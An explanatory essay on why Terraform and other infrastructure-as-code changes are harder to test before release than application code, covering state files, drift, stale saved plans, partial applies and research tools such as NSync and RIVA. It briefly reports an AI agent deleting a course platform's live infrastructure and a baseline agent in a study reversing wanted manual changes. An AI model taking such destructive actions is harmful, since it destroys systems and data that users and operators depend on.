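# Why infrastructure changes are harder to test before release than application code

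## What does testing before release mean for code, and for infrastructure?

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks, databases and access permissions in text files, which a software tool uses to create and manage them. *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (2025) calls these "machine-readable definition files". Engineers used to do this work by hand, typing commands or clicking through a web console. O'Reilly's *What Is Infrastructure as Code?*, the opening chapter of a handbook first published in 2016, attributes mistakes and inconsistent systems to manual work, because people decide anew how to carry out each change. The handbook's definition of infrastructure as code also includes software engineering practices such as automated testing.

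The way developers test application code before release only partly works for infrastructure. Application code does what a program's users came for, such as working out a bill or showing a timetable. Developers usually run it many times on their own machines before anyone depends on it. But a change to infrastructure often gets its first full trial in production, the live system that users rely on.

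Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, is a common choice for this work. The provider is the company whose cloud service creates and runs the infrastructure, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Each thing the provider manages, such as a database, a virtual network or an access rule, is a resource. According to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, an engineer first writes or edits a configuration, the set of files that describe the wanted infrastructure. Terraform then computes a plan, a list of the resources it would create, update or destroy. Once someone approves the plan, Terraform applies it by sending the corresponding requests to the provider. It records which real resources belong to the configuration in a state file.

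Other tools, such as Pulumi and AWS CDK, let engineers describe infrastructure in a general-purpose language like TypeScript or Python. By August 2022, researchers had catalogued 37,712 such programs in public repositories. A general-purpose language makes some tests easier to write, but the program still results in requests to a provider.

### Two changes to a course website

Suppose a small school runs a website where students enrol in courses and pay for them. The site's configuration describes a virtual network, a server that runs the code, and a database that holds enrolments and payments. The staff make two changes in one week.

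Suppose a site that charges students for late payments needs two changes, one to its code and one to its configuration. The fee is 5 dollars for each day a payment is late, up to 50 dollars, but the function that computes it counts the due date as a late day. Students who pay on the due date are billed 5 dollars, so a developer corrects the function. The site's database also accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, so an engineer edits the configuration file to put the database in a private part of the network that only the server can reach. Each edit is a few lines long, and a colleague reviews both in the same way.

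To test the fee function, the developer picks some cases and writes down the right answers: nothing owed on the due date, 15 dollars after three days, 50 dollars after thirty. Automated tests ordinarily work this way. The test code sets up an environment, calls the system with a known input and verifies the result, as Bender describes in *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing at Google. Google calls a test of narrow scope, such as a single class or method, a unit test. It also sorts tests by the resources they may use. A small test must run in a single process and may not use the network or the disk, or even pause, which keeps it fast and its results consistent. Automation can then repeat it thousands of times a day.

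A passing test shows that the function gives the expected answers for the tested inputs. Because the same code will run in production, it will give the same answers there. The developer may still have misread the school's fee policy or forgotten a case, such as a payment dated before the invoice. Apart from such mistakes, the result is close to certain, and the test takes under a second.

The network change has no function that a test can call, so the engineer runs a series of checks instead, which Google Cloud lists in increasing order of cost, running time and depth. The first checks create nothing at the provider. Microsoft's *Infrastructure as Code Testing* lists the kinds of fault that linting (automatic checking of the text) finds, such as inconsistent naming, stray formatting, and hard-coded values where a parameter belongs. A tidy configuration passes linting even if it puts the database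 in the wrong network.

Reading the plan is a more thorough check. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the configuration and proposes actions to make the two match, without carrying them out. The school would need to check whether Terraform will alter the database in place or destroy it and create another. In an example from HashiCorp's introduction to the tool, editing a virtual network's properties leads Terraform to recreate the whole network. An engineer can also check the plan against automated rules. In the 2020 essay *Automated testing tools for Infrastructure as Code*, the software practitioner digitalronin plans two storage buckets, one encrypted and one not, and a policy tool rejects the plan because of the unencrypted one. The school could write a rule that rejects any plan to replace a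 database.

A plan only predicts what a change will do, so the change can still fail after the plan passes every rule. digitalronin often saw Terraform accept a configuration that AWS then rejected because a database name was too long.

The engineer has to deploy the configuration to get firmer evidence. The module tests that Microsoft describes create real resources, check them and then delete them. The school's engineer would build a second network, server and database in a test account, check that the new server can connect to the new database and that an outside computer cannot, and then delete everything. A pass shows that the provider accepts the configuration and that a fresh copy behaves as intended.

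The test builds an empty database inside a private network, though, while the release moves an existing database that is full of records and connected to a live site. The engineer can narrow the gap by deploying the old configuration first, loading some invented student records and then applying the change. But suppose that two years ago someone in the accounts office set up a nightly export that connects to the database from a desktop computer. The configuration files don't include this export, so a copy built from them won't either, and the private network will cut it off on the night of the release.

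### Five conditions that make a unit test informative

The late-fee test reveals a lot with little effort because five conditions hold. Ordinary code meets them automatically, so developers seldom have to think about them.

When testing application code, the tester can control the inputs. In a test of a fee calculation, for example, everything that can affect the fee goes in as an argument. Bender calls the ideal a hermetic test, one that contains all the information it needs to set up, run and clear away its environment, and that does not rely on a shared database. The result of an infrastructure change, however, depends on both the configuration and whatever the account holds at that moment, including things that other people have altered. Even after engineers have previewed a change, HashiCorp advises them to check the final plan again before applying it, because changes to the target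 system in the meantime can give the same edit a different effect.

When code depends on an outside service that is slow or costly to use, a test can replace it with a test double, a faithful stand-in that returns prepared answers. The fee function doesn't need one. In the network change, the outside service is the provider, and its behaviour is most of what the engineer wants to learn about. Emulators are programs that respond like the provider's interface but create no real resources. Girardi and Kalyvas, in *Test AWS infrastructure by using LocalStack and Terraform Tests*, recommend one for testing AWS configurations quickly and without cloud charges. But digitalronin points out that an emulator adds a source of error, since a surprising result may come from the configuration or from a flaw in the emulator.

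Testing before release relies on a test environment that resembles the release environment. For the fee function, the difference between a laptop and the school's server hardly matters, but a change to the database changes the environment itself. For the most thorough tests, Google Cloud recommends a fresh environment as similar as possible to production, which it says is costly but gives the most confidence.

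Tests of application code usually run much faster than tests of infrastructure. digitalronin put the time to create one AWS database at about 20 minutes, and a test that only launched a server, checked its name tag and deleted it took 106 seconds. Those figures are from 2020 and will have changed, but a developer correcting the fee function can run its tests a hundred times while the engineer waits for one database. Most of those runs will fail before the developer reaches a correct version. Developers like to work this way, but an engineer can't when each test takes 20 minutes.

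When the fee test fails, it reports an error and does no harm. A live infrastructure test creates and deletes real resources, so Google Cloud tells engineers to isolate the test environment from production in case the clean-up step deletes something that matters. The release itself changes production, and a mistaken apply can permanently delete the students' records.

### Application code has dependencies too

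A developer might well reply that this comparison is unfair because the late-fee function is the easiest kind of code to test. The rest of the school's site reads from the database and charges cards through a payment company. Tests of that code need a stand-in for the payment company, run in an environment unlike production, and could charge a real card if somebody configured them badly.

There is good evidence for this objection. In *Larger Testing*, another chapter on Google's practice, Graves notes that the engineer who writes a mock (a test double with scripted replies) usually did not write the real service and may misunderstand it. Mocks also go out of date, because nothing alerts the engineer when the real service changes. The risk of error grows with the number of doubles. In Graves's illustration, if two services each have a double that is only 10 per cent accurate, the chance that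 both are right is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, which leaves a 99 per cent chance of a bug. Even if ten doubles are each 95 per cent likely to be right and fail independently, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is wrong.

Language models have not solved the problem. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, took 165 sets of tests from real Java and Python projects, removed the mocks and had six models and three coding agents (models that run commands and edit files in a loop) rewrite them. On the Python tasks, about 86 per cent of the agents' test cases passed. The agents averaged only 49 out of 100 for how closely their mocks' scripted replies agreed with those in reference tests that people had written and checked, a mismatch that was hard to see from the pass rate. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, since a reply can differ from the reference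 and still be true to the real service. The researchers had also deliberately put the real services' code out of the agents' reach.

Coding agents also use mocks more often. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million code commits from 2025 and found that 36 per cent of the agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of other commits to tests. These figures don't show how many of the mocks were wrong, but a team with more mocks has more to update when the real systems change.

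The difference between application code and infrastructure is one of degree, and it depends on how much of a change can still be tested without outside services. A developer working on payment code can move the fee calculation, refund rules and receipt wording into functions that never contact the payment company, test those thoroughly, and leave only a thin layer that contacts it. The database is not much of an obstacle either, because Bender's medium-sized tests, which stay on one machine, are allowed to start a real one there. By contrast, without the provider, all that remains of the network change is a text file. Google Cloud likewise says that testing application code mostly means testing its business logic, while fully testing infrastructure code requires real cloud resources, and that a whole architecture cannot be tested with unit tests alone.

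Database migrations, the scripts that change the structure of stored data, resemble application code in some ways and infrastructure in others. Suppose the school wants every enrolment to record a campus, and a developer writes a script that adds a compulsory campus column to the table. As with application code, the developer can test the script in seconds on a laptop, using the same database program as production, and throw the copy of the database away if the script fails. In production, however, the outcome depends on the existing rows. Some old enrolments may belong to a campus that has closed, and the table may be so large that the change blocks the site for several minutes. Testing on a recent copy of the real data would expose both problems, but it would also put students' records on a laptop. A bad migration can also damage data that no corrected script will restore, so teams that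 are relaxed about releasing code are often rightly nervous about releasing migrations.

Google's experience suggests that the difference in degree matters. When Graves wrote, configuration changes were the leading cause of Google's major outages, including a global outage in 2013 after someone released an untested network configuration. Graves gives reasons that also apply to the school's network file. People write configuration in special languages, they often release it faster than programs, and it can be harder to test.

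### The case for testing infrastructure like other code

Many practitioners conclude from the same facts that infrastructure needs more testing, done in the same way as for everything else. O'Reilly's *Core Practice*, a chapter from the second edition of the infrastructure handbook, observes that a strong focus on testing gives good results for application code and calls it reasonable to expect the same for infrastructure code. The third edition argues against the belief that infrastructure changes too rarely to justify automated tests, since security patches, new features and performance problems all force changes. It holds that small changes, each followed by a test, are safer than large ones made after a long approval process. On this view, testing also improves design, because engineers who have to test a network by itself will build networks that can work independently.

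Some of the gap between infrastructure and application testing was due to neglect. In *adventures in the terraform dsl part vi towards a unit testing framework*, alexharv074 (2019) complained that people had used Terraform in production for five years without a unit testing framework, and put this down to a lack of demand among engineers. Terraform has since gained its own testing framework, which Girardi and Kalyvas pair with an emulator. digitalronin opens an essay with the reasons infrastructure tests are slow and difficult, but still argues for them on cost, because briefly running some test resources nearly always costs less than the engineers' time that a missed fault would take up.

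The software company Atlassian has described how one of its teams ran more than 22 clusters (groups of servers that act as one system) for the company's own developers and released changes to them several times a day. The team built a pipeline that creates a cluster for each change to the main version of the code, checks that the cluster does what the team promises its users (for instance, that a program can start or that its logs arrive), and then destroys it. The pipeline caught more than seven faults that both code review and manual testing had missed. Some were simple, such as a wrong name in a file. Others could not have been found by reading the files, such as when an update to the operating system's kernel made an existing configuration misbehave.

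By the team's own count, the pipeline caught about seven faults, a modest number, but each was on its way to live clusters. The team tested every change automatically, as with other code, but could not make the runs as quick or isolated as ordinary software tests. New permissions sometimes took up to two minutes to reach the servers that needed them, so the engineers added a two-minute pause to each run. One network connection took about ten minutes to attach, so they stopped recreating it. Each cluster also needed a link that only another team could set up, which limited how many tests could run at the same time. By default, the team's clean-up tool tries to delete everything in an AWS account. Filters can restrict it, but Atlassian's article still recommends a separate account for such tests, ideally one that contains nothing important.

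## Why can the same configuration do different things on different days?

Atlassian's pipeline built every test cluster from nothing, so each run started from the same state. The starting state of a release can vary, so an engineer can apply a configuration on Monday, apply the identical file on Friday, and find that Terraform now plans to delete a server.

An apply depends on the configuration, the state file and the real infrastructure at that moment, whereas the late-fee function depends only on its arguments. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* lists the same three inputs for a plan, calling them the written configuration, the prior state and the data that a refresh returns. Code review and linting cover only the configuration.

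### How Terraform computes a plan

The state file mainly matches names in the configuration to real resources. The configuration might call the school's server "web", while AWS identifies it only by an ID such as i-abcd1234, and the state file records that both refer to the same server. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and found resources by their labels, which failed because some resources and some providers don't support labels. The file also stores a copy of each resource's attributes (a server's size, a network's address range) and records which resources depend on which.

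Terraform starts planning with a refresh, in which it queries the provider for the current attributes of each resource in the state file, using the recorded identifier, and updates its copy in memory. It then compares each resource in the configuration with that copy. If a resource has no entry in the state file, Terraform plans to create it. If it has an entry and the attributes match, Terraform plans no change. If they differ, Terraform plans to update the resource, or to delete and recreate it if the provider cannot change that attribute on an existing resource. Terraform also plans to delete any resource that is in the state file but no longer in the configuration.

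Terraform looks up only the identifiers it already has and never requests a list of everything in the account from the provider. This causes most of the surprises described below.

HashiCorp reports that its larger users often turn off the refresh, because each lookup takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit how many requests an account may send in a given time. Terraform then assumes its stored copy is accurate. The resulting plan may be correct, but it is based on the infrastructure as it was at the last refresh.

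Some configurations also look up information from the provider each time they run. The one in HashiCorp's tutorial finds the newest Ubuntu machine image (the disk template from which a server starts) and builds a server from it. When Ubuntu's publisher releases a new image, the lookup returns a different result even though the file hasn't changed. Since AWS cannot change an existing server's image, the next plan would replace the server. The tutorial shows two different image identifiers for the same lookup, probably because someone ran its examples at different times.

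### One file, three runs

Suppose the school's configuration describes three resources, the network, the server and the database, and nobody edits it. An engineer runs Terraform three times, each time with a different state file.

In the first run the state file is correct. Terraform looks up the three identifiers, finds three resources that match the configuration, and reports that there is nothing to do.

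In the second run the state file is missing, perhaps because the engineer has a new laptop. Terraform keeps state in a local file by default, and HashiCorp's *State* warns that a team can lose a file kept this way. The network, server and database are all still running, but Terraform has no identifiers to look up, so it plans to create all three. If the engineer approves, AWS will normally accept a second network and a second server and bill the school for them. It will reject a second database with the same name, but the error appears only at apply. If the configuration lets the provider generate the name, AWS accepts the second database too, and the new server connects to a database with no student records.

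The third run uses a state file from last year, which the engineer found in a backup. Last year's configuration also included a server for the exam site. A colleague has since moved that server into a separate configuration, and the server is still running. The old state file lists four resources, all of which exist, but the current configuration describes only three, so Terraform plans to delete the exam server. It can do this without the old configuration because the state file records the dependencies that determine the order of deletion.

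The plan would at least show one deletion, and a careful reader might stop there. Terraform also has a destroy command, which deletes everything the state file lists. An engineer who ran it to remove the duplicates from the second run, with the old state file in place, would delete the live network, server and database along with the exam server. Terraform's confirmation prompt includes the warning "There is no undo." An AI agent deleted the infrastructure of the course platform DataTalks.Club in a similar way.

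Linting and schema checks would return the same result before each of these runs, because the file had not changed. Even a test deployment into an empty account would pass each time.

A state file can also be wrong without being lost. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes a fault in two Terraform releases that made some applies report success while saving an empty state file, so that the next plan would start as in the second run. In HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, the reader creates a server in one AWS region and then changes the region setting. Terraform looks for the server's identifier in the wrong region, doesn't find it, and reports that the server has been deleted. If the reader had accepted the resulting change to Terraform's records, Terraform would have dropped a running server from them. Bad credentials can have a similar effect. A HashiCorp support article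 describes a case in which Terraform lacked permission to read some existing resources and proposed creating them again.

### A port opened by hand

Usually, though, the state file is fine and the infrastructure has changed. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* defines drift as a difference between the real infrastructure and the configuration. Drift happens when a resource fails, when somebody changes a setting by hand, or when another automated tool does.

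One Friday evening the school's payment company starts sending its confirmations to a new port, a numbered entry point for network connections. The school's firewall blocks them, so the site still lists students who have paid as owing money. The engineer on call opens the port in AWS's web console and checks that payments are arriving, but nobody updates the configuration.

Ten days later a colleague edits the file to change a label on the server. The plan includes the new label, but it also removes a firewall rule that the colleague has never seen. The team treats the configuration as the authority, and it doesn't mention the rule. Closing an unexplained opening to the internet also looks like good practice, so the colleague approves the plan. Once the rule is gone, the confirmations stop.

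Terraform worked as intended here. If the Friday engineer had opened the port to the whole internet and forgotten about it, or if an intruder had opened it, the school would want the same plan. But the plan doesn't include the reason for the rule, so a reviewer cannot tell a fix from a mistake.

The result also depends on how the configuration declares the firewall's rules. If it lists them inside the firewall resource, Terraform compares the whole list and removes the hand-made rule. If it declares each rule as a separate resource, the hand-made rule has no entry in the state file, and Terraform leaves the port open. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* starts with a server in one firewall group and has the reader create a second group by hand, open port 8080 in it, and attach it to the server. By the rules above, the next apply would detach the new group from the server, because the file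 lists the server's groups, but would leave the group itself in the account, where no configuration mentions it.

In *terraform apply when external change happens*, the practitioner Bellavance (2021) used small experiments on AWS to determine which outside changes Terraform reverses. He changed real resources with AWS's command-line tool and then ran a new plan.

| What someone changed outside Terraform | What the next ordinary plan does |
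|---|---|
| A setting that the configuration specifies | Changes it back |
| A setting that the configuration leaves out, but which has a default value | Changes it back to the default |
| A setting that the configuration leaves out and which has no default | Leaves it alone |
| A new resource, such as an extra subnet (a section of the network) | Nothing; Terraform never looks it up |

The second row surprises people. Bellavance's file had no line about whether new servers in a subnet should get public addresses. He turned the setting on by hand, and Terraform planned to turn it back off, which is the default. The setting for a server's extra private addresses has no default. When he added one, Terraform printed a note about the change and then reported that the infrastructure matched the configuration.

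That note has since become rarer. According to HashiCorp, Terraform 1.2 and later versions mention outside changes only when they relate to something the plan would modify, because the longer lists had become a nuisance in large configurations. Bellavance ran his tests before version 1.2 came out, so someone repeating the extra-address test today would probably see only that there were no changes to make.

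HashiCorp's support staff advise that unexpected planned changes nearly always go away once someone adjusts the configuration, and Bellavance concludes that teams should avoid making changes outside Terraform. A team that followed this advice strictly would have much less drift, but some changes aren't made by people. In one of HashiCorp's examples of an outside change, the processor count of a batch-processing service went from 0 to 2, and AWS adjusts that kind of number automatically as work arrives. Setting Terraform to ignore such an attribute works, but its plans will then no longer reverse a bad value there either.

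Engineers also have reasons to bypass the tool. Yang, Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, describe three in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), drawn from interviews with a major cloud provider. During an incident, engineers need the fix immediately. When they tune performance, they try many values, and clicking a button for each trial is easier than writing and deploying code. When they debug, they switch on extra logging that Terraform does little to support. These changes become drift when nobody copies them back into the configuration.

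None of this shows how often the problem occurs. GitLab's *Terraform Broken Main*, a page of instructions for the engineers who run the company's code-hosting service, describes a daily job that checks whether Terraform would change anything. The causes it lists include changes that someone merged into the configuration but never applied, or applied only in part, and changes from outside. GitLab evidently expects the daily check to find something, but the page doesn't record how often it does. The interviews that Yang and colleagues report don't give a frequency either.

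### Two people, one state file

Application developers can run tests at the same time without affecting each other because each has a private copy of the code. Engineers who share infrastructure also share the state file that lists its resources. Suppose two of them apply changes at the same moment, one adding a backup server and the other a mail server. Both runs read the same state file, create their servers and write the file back, and the later write replaces the earlier one. Both servers now exist, but the state file lists only one, so the next plan will include creating the other again.

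Terraform uses a lock to prevent two runs from writing the state at the same time. According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, Terraform takes the lock automatically for any operation that could write the state, and stops if it cannot get the lock. Not every storage service that can hold a state file supports locking. Terraform also has a command that removes a lock by force, which is useful when a crashed run has left one behind but dangerous when the other run is still going.

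Terraform's state lock only blocks other Terraform runs that use the same state file. It doesn't stop changes made by an engineer in the web console, by a script, or by another team whose separate configuration touches the same network.

It also lasts only as long as each run, whereas people may take hours to review a plan. To cover that gap, an engineer can save the plan to a file and apply that same file later. HashiCorp says this guarantees that Terraform applies exactly the changes the team approved, even if a different machine applies them at a different time. Terraform first checks whether the saved plan is still valid. A reply in kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how. Every version of the state has a serial number, which increases each time Terraform saves a new version, and an identifier for the whole series. The saved plan contains both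 values from the version it started from. If the plan started from version 41 and a colleague's apply has since produced version 42, Terraform rejects the plan as stale.

The check compares two labels and never contacts the provider about the resources. Editing the infrastructure by hand leaves the state file at version 41, so the saved plan still passes. Bellavance tested this by saving a plan to change a server from AWS's "micro" size to "medium", changing the real server to "small" by hand, and then applying the saved plan. Terraform made it "medium" without reporting the manual change. If an outside change affects something the plan doesn't touch, Terraform leaves it in place and doesn't detect it until the next refresh.

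This is harmless for a server's size, but it matters more when the plan deletes something. Suppose the school saves a plan on Monday to remove a spare server, and on Tuesday someone copies the exam site onto it because the usual machine has failed. On Wednesday the saved plan passes the stale check, and Terraform deletes the server. Even a fresh plan would have missed the copied site, because Terraform does not compare the contents of a server's disk.

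The check can also reject a plan that is probably fine. kansberry's team ran two workflows at once that shared one configuration. The first made no changes to it, yet the second failed with the stale-plan error. kansberry then compared the serial number before and after a run without changes and found it was the same. According to the explanation in the thread, that should have kept the plan valid. The thread doesn't explain why the error occurred anyway.

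If an engineer doesn't save the plan, Terraform refreshes again at apply time, computes a new plan, and asks for approval, so changes made outside Terraform show up in it. This works well if someone reads the new plan. Automated pipelines tend to use an option that skips the approval step, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* recommends that teams who do so make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. A team running a pipeline unattended has to choose between running the reviewed actions on infrastructure that may have changed and running up-to-date actions that nobody has reviewed. I know of no equivalent choice in releasing the late-fee function.

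### Can agents find and repair drift?

Reconciling the configuration with a hand-made change is tedious because someone has to find out what changed, decide whether to keep it, and write it into the right part of a large set of files. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which uses a language model for this work. NSync reads the provider's log of requests, because changes made in the web console and through Terraform both end up as requests to AWS. The log therefore also covers new resources that Terraform would never look up. NSync discards requests that only read data, uses the model to label the rest (this one created a server, that one attached a disk), and cancels out anything created and later deleted. An agent then edits the configuration to match the remaining changes.

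The agent cannot test its edits the way a coding agent runs a test suite, because applying them would alter live infrastructure, so Yang and colleagues gave it read-only tools. The most useful one cuts the output of a Terraform plan down to the resources that have drifted and adds where each appears in the files.

To measure this, the researchers needed examples of drift with a known right answer. They took five public Terraform projects, ranging from 47 to 1,930 resources, and collected typical maintenance tasks, mostly from AWS's operating instructions. For each task, a language model wrote an altered version of each project's configuration, and the researchers deployed it to check that it worked, which gave them 372 cases. In each case, they deployed the original project, then applied the altered configuration from a separate workspace so that the original project's state file did not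 record the change. An agent succeeded if a Terraform plan for its edited configuration, run against the true state, proposed nothing except importing (adding to the state file) the resources created outside the original project.

The comparison agent used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary tools for editing files and running commands. With three attempts per case, NSync succeeded at least once in 97 per cent of cases and the comparison agent in 71 per cent. On a single attempt, the figures were 80 and 49 per cent. The comparison agent often went wrong by relying on Terraform's plan, which is based on the assumption that the configuration is correct and lists the steps for undoing the outside change. The agent sometimes concluded that it should carry out those steps, which in the school's case would mean closing the payment port. When the researchers removed the trimmed drift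 report from NSync on one project, its success rate there fell from 98 to 60 per cent, close to the comparison agent's 57.

The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a team with real drift, because three attempts help only if someone can tell which is right. The researchers could tell because they had the true state file, which such a team lacks. At the single-attempt rate, one repair in five would be wrong. Newer models might well do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already old by 2026. The cases were also tidier than real drift, since every change began as a valid Terraform configuration. NSync treats every change it finds as one the team wants to keep, so it would write a forgotten open port into the configuration just as it would the payment fix. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted drift to future work.

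A repair also depends on the agent's tools being accurate. In HashiCorp's wrong-region exercise, Terraform reported the deletion of a server that was running normally, and an agent could easily have believed it. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this problem. One agent goes through the specification and decides what to check, and another writes and runs the checks. The first agent is not allowed to reach a conclusion about any item until it has results from a set number of different tools, normally two, on the theory that different tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

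The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that deploys small cloud services, injects faults, and has an agent detect, locate or explain them. To imitate unreliable tools, they made the tool for reading either logs or performance measurements return nothing. With one tool broken, RIVA solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on average, while a single ordinary agent with the same tools solved 27.3 per cent. With every tool working, RIVA solved 43.8 per cent and the ordinary agent 28.0 per cent.

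I would not read much into the first pair. The ordinary agent did almost as well with a broken tool as without one, so RIVA had little lost performance to recover. RIVA also did better with broken tools than with working ones, which suggests that the results are noisy. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with working tools to the division of labour, because an agent that only interprets results doesn't fill its context with failed commands. When they required three different tools for each item instead of two, RIVA solved nothing, because the benchmark didn't have three ways to check the same thing and the agents kept looping until they ran out of steps.

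Abuzakuk and colleagues set out to detect drift, but the faults in the AIOpsLab benchmark are not drift in a Terraform project. They call the benchmark too restrictive and want one closer to real deployments, where an agent could inspect the environment directly.

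## Can the cloud provider's behaviour be checked without the provider?

AWS can reject a configuration that passed every offline check, even when the state file is correct and nobody else changes the account. The code that accepts or rejects requests runs on AWS's servers, and customers cannot read it. Engineers outside AWS learn its rules from documentation, error messages and experience, so an offline check covers only the rules that someone has learned and written into it.

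### Four checks, from the text to the real thing

Terraform users have four ways to check a configuration. A syntax check reads only the text and finds faults such as a missing bracket. A schema check compares the text with the list of valid resource types and attributes in the provider's plugin (the part of Terraform that communicates with one provider). This check catches a misspelt attribute, or a word where a number belongs. The plan and the apply come after these two checks.

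| Check | What it uses | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text | A missing bracket | A misspelt attribute |
| Schema | The text and the plugin's list | A misspelt attribute | An edit that replaces the database |
| Plan | The text, the list, the state file and current attributes | An edit that replaces the database | Two subnets that claim the same addresses |
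| Apply | The provider's own servers | Two subnets that claim the same addresses | A nightly export that the new network cuts off |

Linters and policy tools can check more rules before changes are applied, but they leave gaps. In *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024) note that the popular tools Checkov and TFSec mainly look for breaches of security and company policy, and that TFLint checks each attribute separately. The paper describes a similar limit in Terraform's plugins, which can require a virtual machine's priority to be either "Regular" or "Spot" but cannot compare the machine with the network it joins.

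Many of a provider's rules concern more than one resource. Suppose the school's engineer gives the server's subnet the address range 10.0.0.0/23 and the database's subnet 10.0.1.0/24. A /23 range fixes the first 23 of an address's 32 bits and leaves 9 free, so the server's subnet has 2⁹ = 512 addresses, from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.1.255. The database's subnet has 256, from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255, all of which are also in the server's range. Each range is valid by itself, so the schema check passes and the plan lists two subnets to create. The provider then creates one and rejects the other because their ranges overlap.

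### What only an apply can show

Some values don't exist until a change is applied. When Terraform plans a new server, AWS has not yet assigned its identifier or address, so the plan shows the placeholder "known after apply". If the school's firewall allows traffic only from the server's address, the planned rule will contain the same placeholder. A reviewer can check that the rule refers to the right server, but not which address it will allow.

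Other errors come from limits that depend on the exact product. Qiu and colleagues confirmed, for example, that on Azure a "Basic" gateway can have at most ten tunnels and a network card can belong to only one virtual machine. The database name that digitalronin saw AWS reject for being too long also broke such a limit.

Permission errors can also appear late. Planning mostly reads from the account, while applying writes to it, so an engineer who can view databases but not create them will get a clean plan and then a failed apply. The infrastructure itself also needs permissions, and a mistake in those can go unnoticed even after the apply succeeds. In *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components*, Vollmer (2026) built a deliberately faulty example in which a Lambda function, a piece of code that AWS runs on demand, needed a bucket (a storage container) in S3, AWS's file storage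 service, but the infrastructure code never gave it permission to use the bucket. The code compiled, AWS CDK generated the deployment files, and the unit tests passed because they used a test double in place of S3. The error appeared only when the function ran in the cloud.

Finally, a provider can accept a change before it has finished making it. Atlassian's engineers had to wait up to two minutes for new permissions to reach their servers. Azure accepts a request to delete a storage container immediately but does the work afterwards, and this takes longer if the container holds more. Until the deletion finishes, a request to create a container with the same name fails. A configuration that replaces a container could therefore work in a trial with a few files and fail in production with a million.

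### An apply that stops halfway

A database can group several edits into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Terraform has no equivalent for changes to networks, servers and access rules. It sends a separate request for each change, ordered only by the dependencies between resources. If a request fails, Terraform records the successful changes in the state file and exits with an error, but does not automatically undo them.

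Suppose the school's plan deletes the firewall rule that lets anyone reach the database and adds a rule that lets in only the server. Neither rule depends on the other, so Terraform may send both requests at once. If the account has permission to delete rules but not to add them, the deletion succeeds and the addition fails. The server then can't reach the database and the site goes down, even though the plan was correct and a colleague had approved it.

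The engineer then has to fix the permission and apply again, or reverse the finished steps by hand. Qiu and colleagues point out that either can be slow, since creating a single resource takes hours in the worst case, and that people may be using the infrastructure during the repair.

### How common are these faults?

Studies of past bugs give a partial answer. For *When Your Infrastructure Is a Buggy Program*, Drosos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2024) collected 24,807 resolved issues from published packages for Ansible, Puppet and Chef, which are mostly known for installing and configuring software on individual machines. They analysed a random sample of 360 bugs by hand, 120 for each tool.

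In 37 per cent of the sample, the run stopped because an operation on the target system or a remote service failed. One Ansible module tried to switch off a plugin on a server by sending the wrong type of web request, which the server rejected. In another 25 per cent, the tool's own code crashed.

The most worrying faults are the 27 per cent in which the run finished successfully but left the system in the wrong state. For example, a Puppet module for the Redis database wrote the password to a file that every user of the machine could read. Users found most of these faults only after a service malfunctioned or went down, so a successful run is weak evidence that the system is in the right state.

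Drosos and colleagues also found that 52 per cent of the bugs depended on the initial state of the target system. A test that always starts from a blank machine will miss many of these bugs. In 37 per cent of these cases, however, the tester could create the necessary state by running the same code with particular inputs.

The sample covers only bugs that people reported publicly and fixed, and the researchers leave open whether the findings apply to Terraform. *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* does cover Terraform, along with Pulumi and AWS CDK, in 447 open-source projects and 94 projects from two companies. Wrong configuration data was the most common defect in both groups. A wrong value of the right type passes a schema check, but the study classified defects from commit messages, which often don't record which check, if any, found the fault.

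The cause can be hard to find even after an error appears. *The Ultimate Configuration Management Tool?* (2025) reports that half of the Ansible users interviewed found the tool hard to debug. Errors appeared late, with little context, or far from their cause. One participant with nine years' experience had spent several hours on a quotation mark error in a file.

### Can somebody write the provider's rules down?

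If engineers had a full list of the provider's rules, an offline check could test a configuration against all of them. Qiu and colleagues built a tool called Zodiac to compile part of such a list for Azure. Zodiac searches public Terraform projects for patterns that nearly all of them follow, since these may be rules.

It starts from 84 templates, such as "if one resource connects to another, this attribute must be the same in both", and collects the patterns that fit them. It then calculates the confidence and lift of each pattern of the form "if X, then Y". Confidence is P(Y|X), the share of cases with X that also have Y. Lift is P(Y|X) / P(Y), which is that share divided by the share of all cases that have Y.

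Suppose the projects contain 1,000 virtual machines. Fifty are spot machines, which are cheap but which Azure may take back at any time. Of these, 49 set an eviction policy, which determines what happens when Azure takes the machine back. Only 60 of all 1,000 machines set one. The confidence is 49/50 = 0.98 and the lift is 0.98/0.06, or about 16, so Azure probably requires the policy for spot machines. If 980 of the 1,000 machines had set one, the lift would be 1, and the pattern would not be evidence of a rule specific to spot machines.

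Public projects rarely include every type of machine, so Zodiac also uses a language model, GPT-4, to fill in missing numbers, such as how many network cards a given machine type can have.

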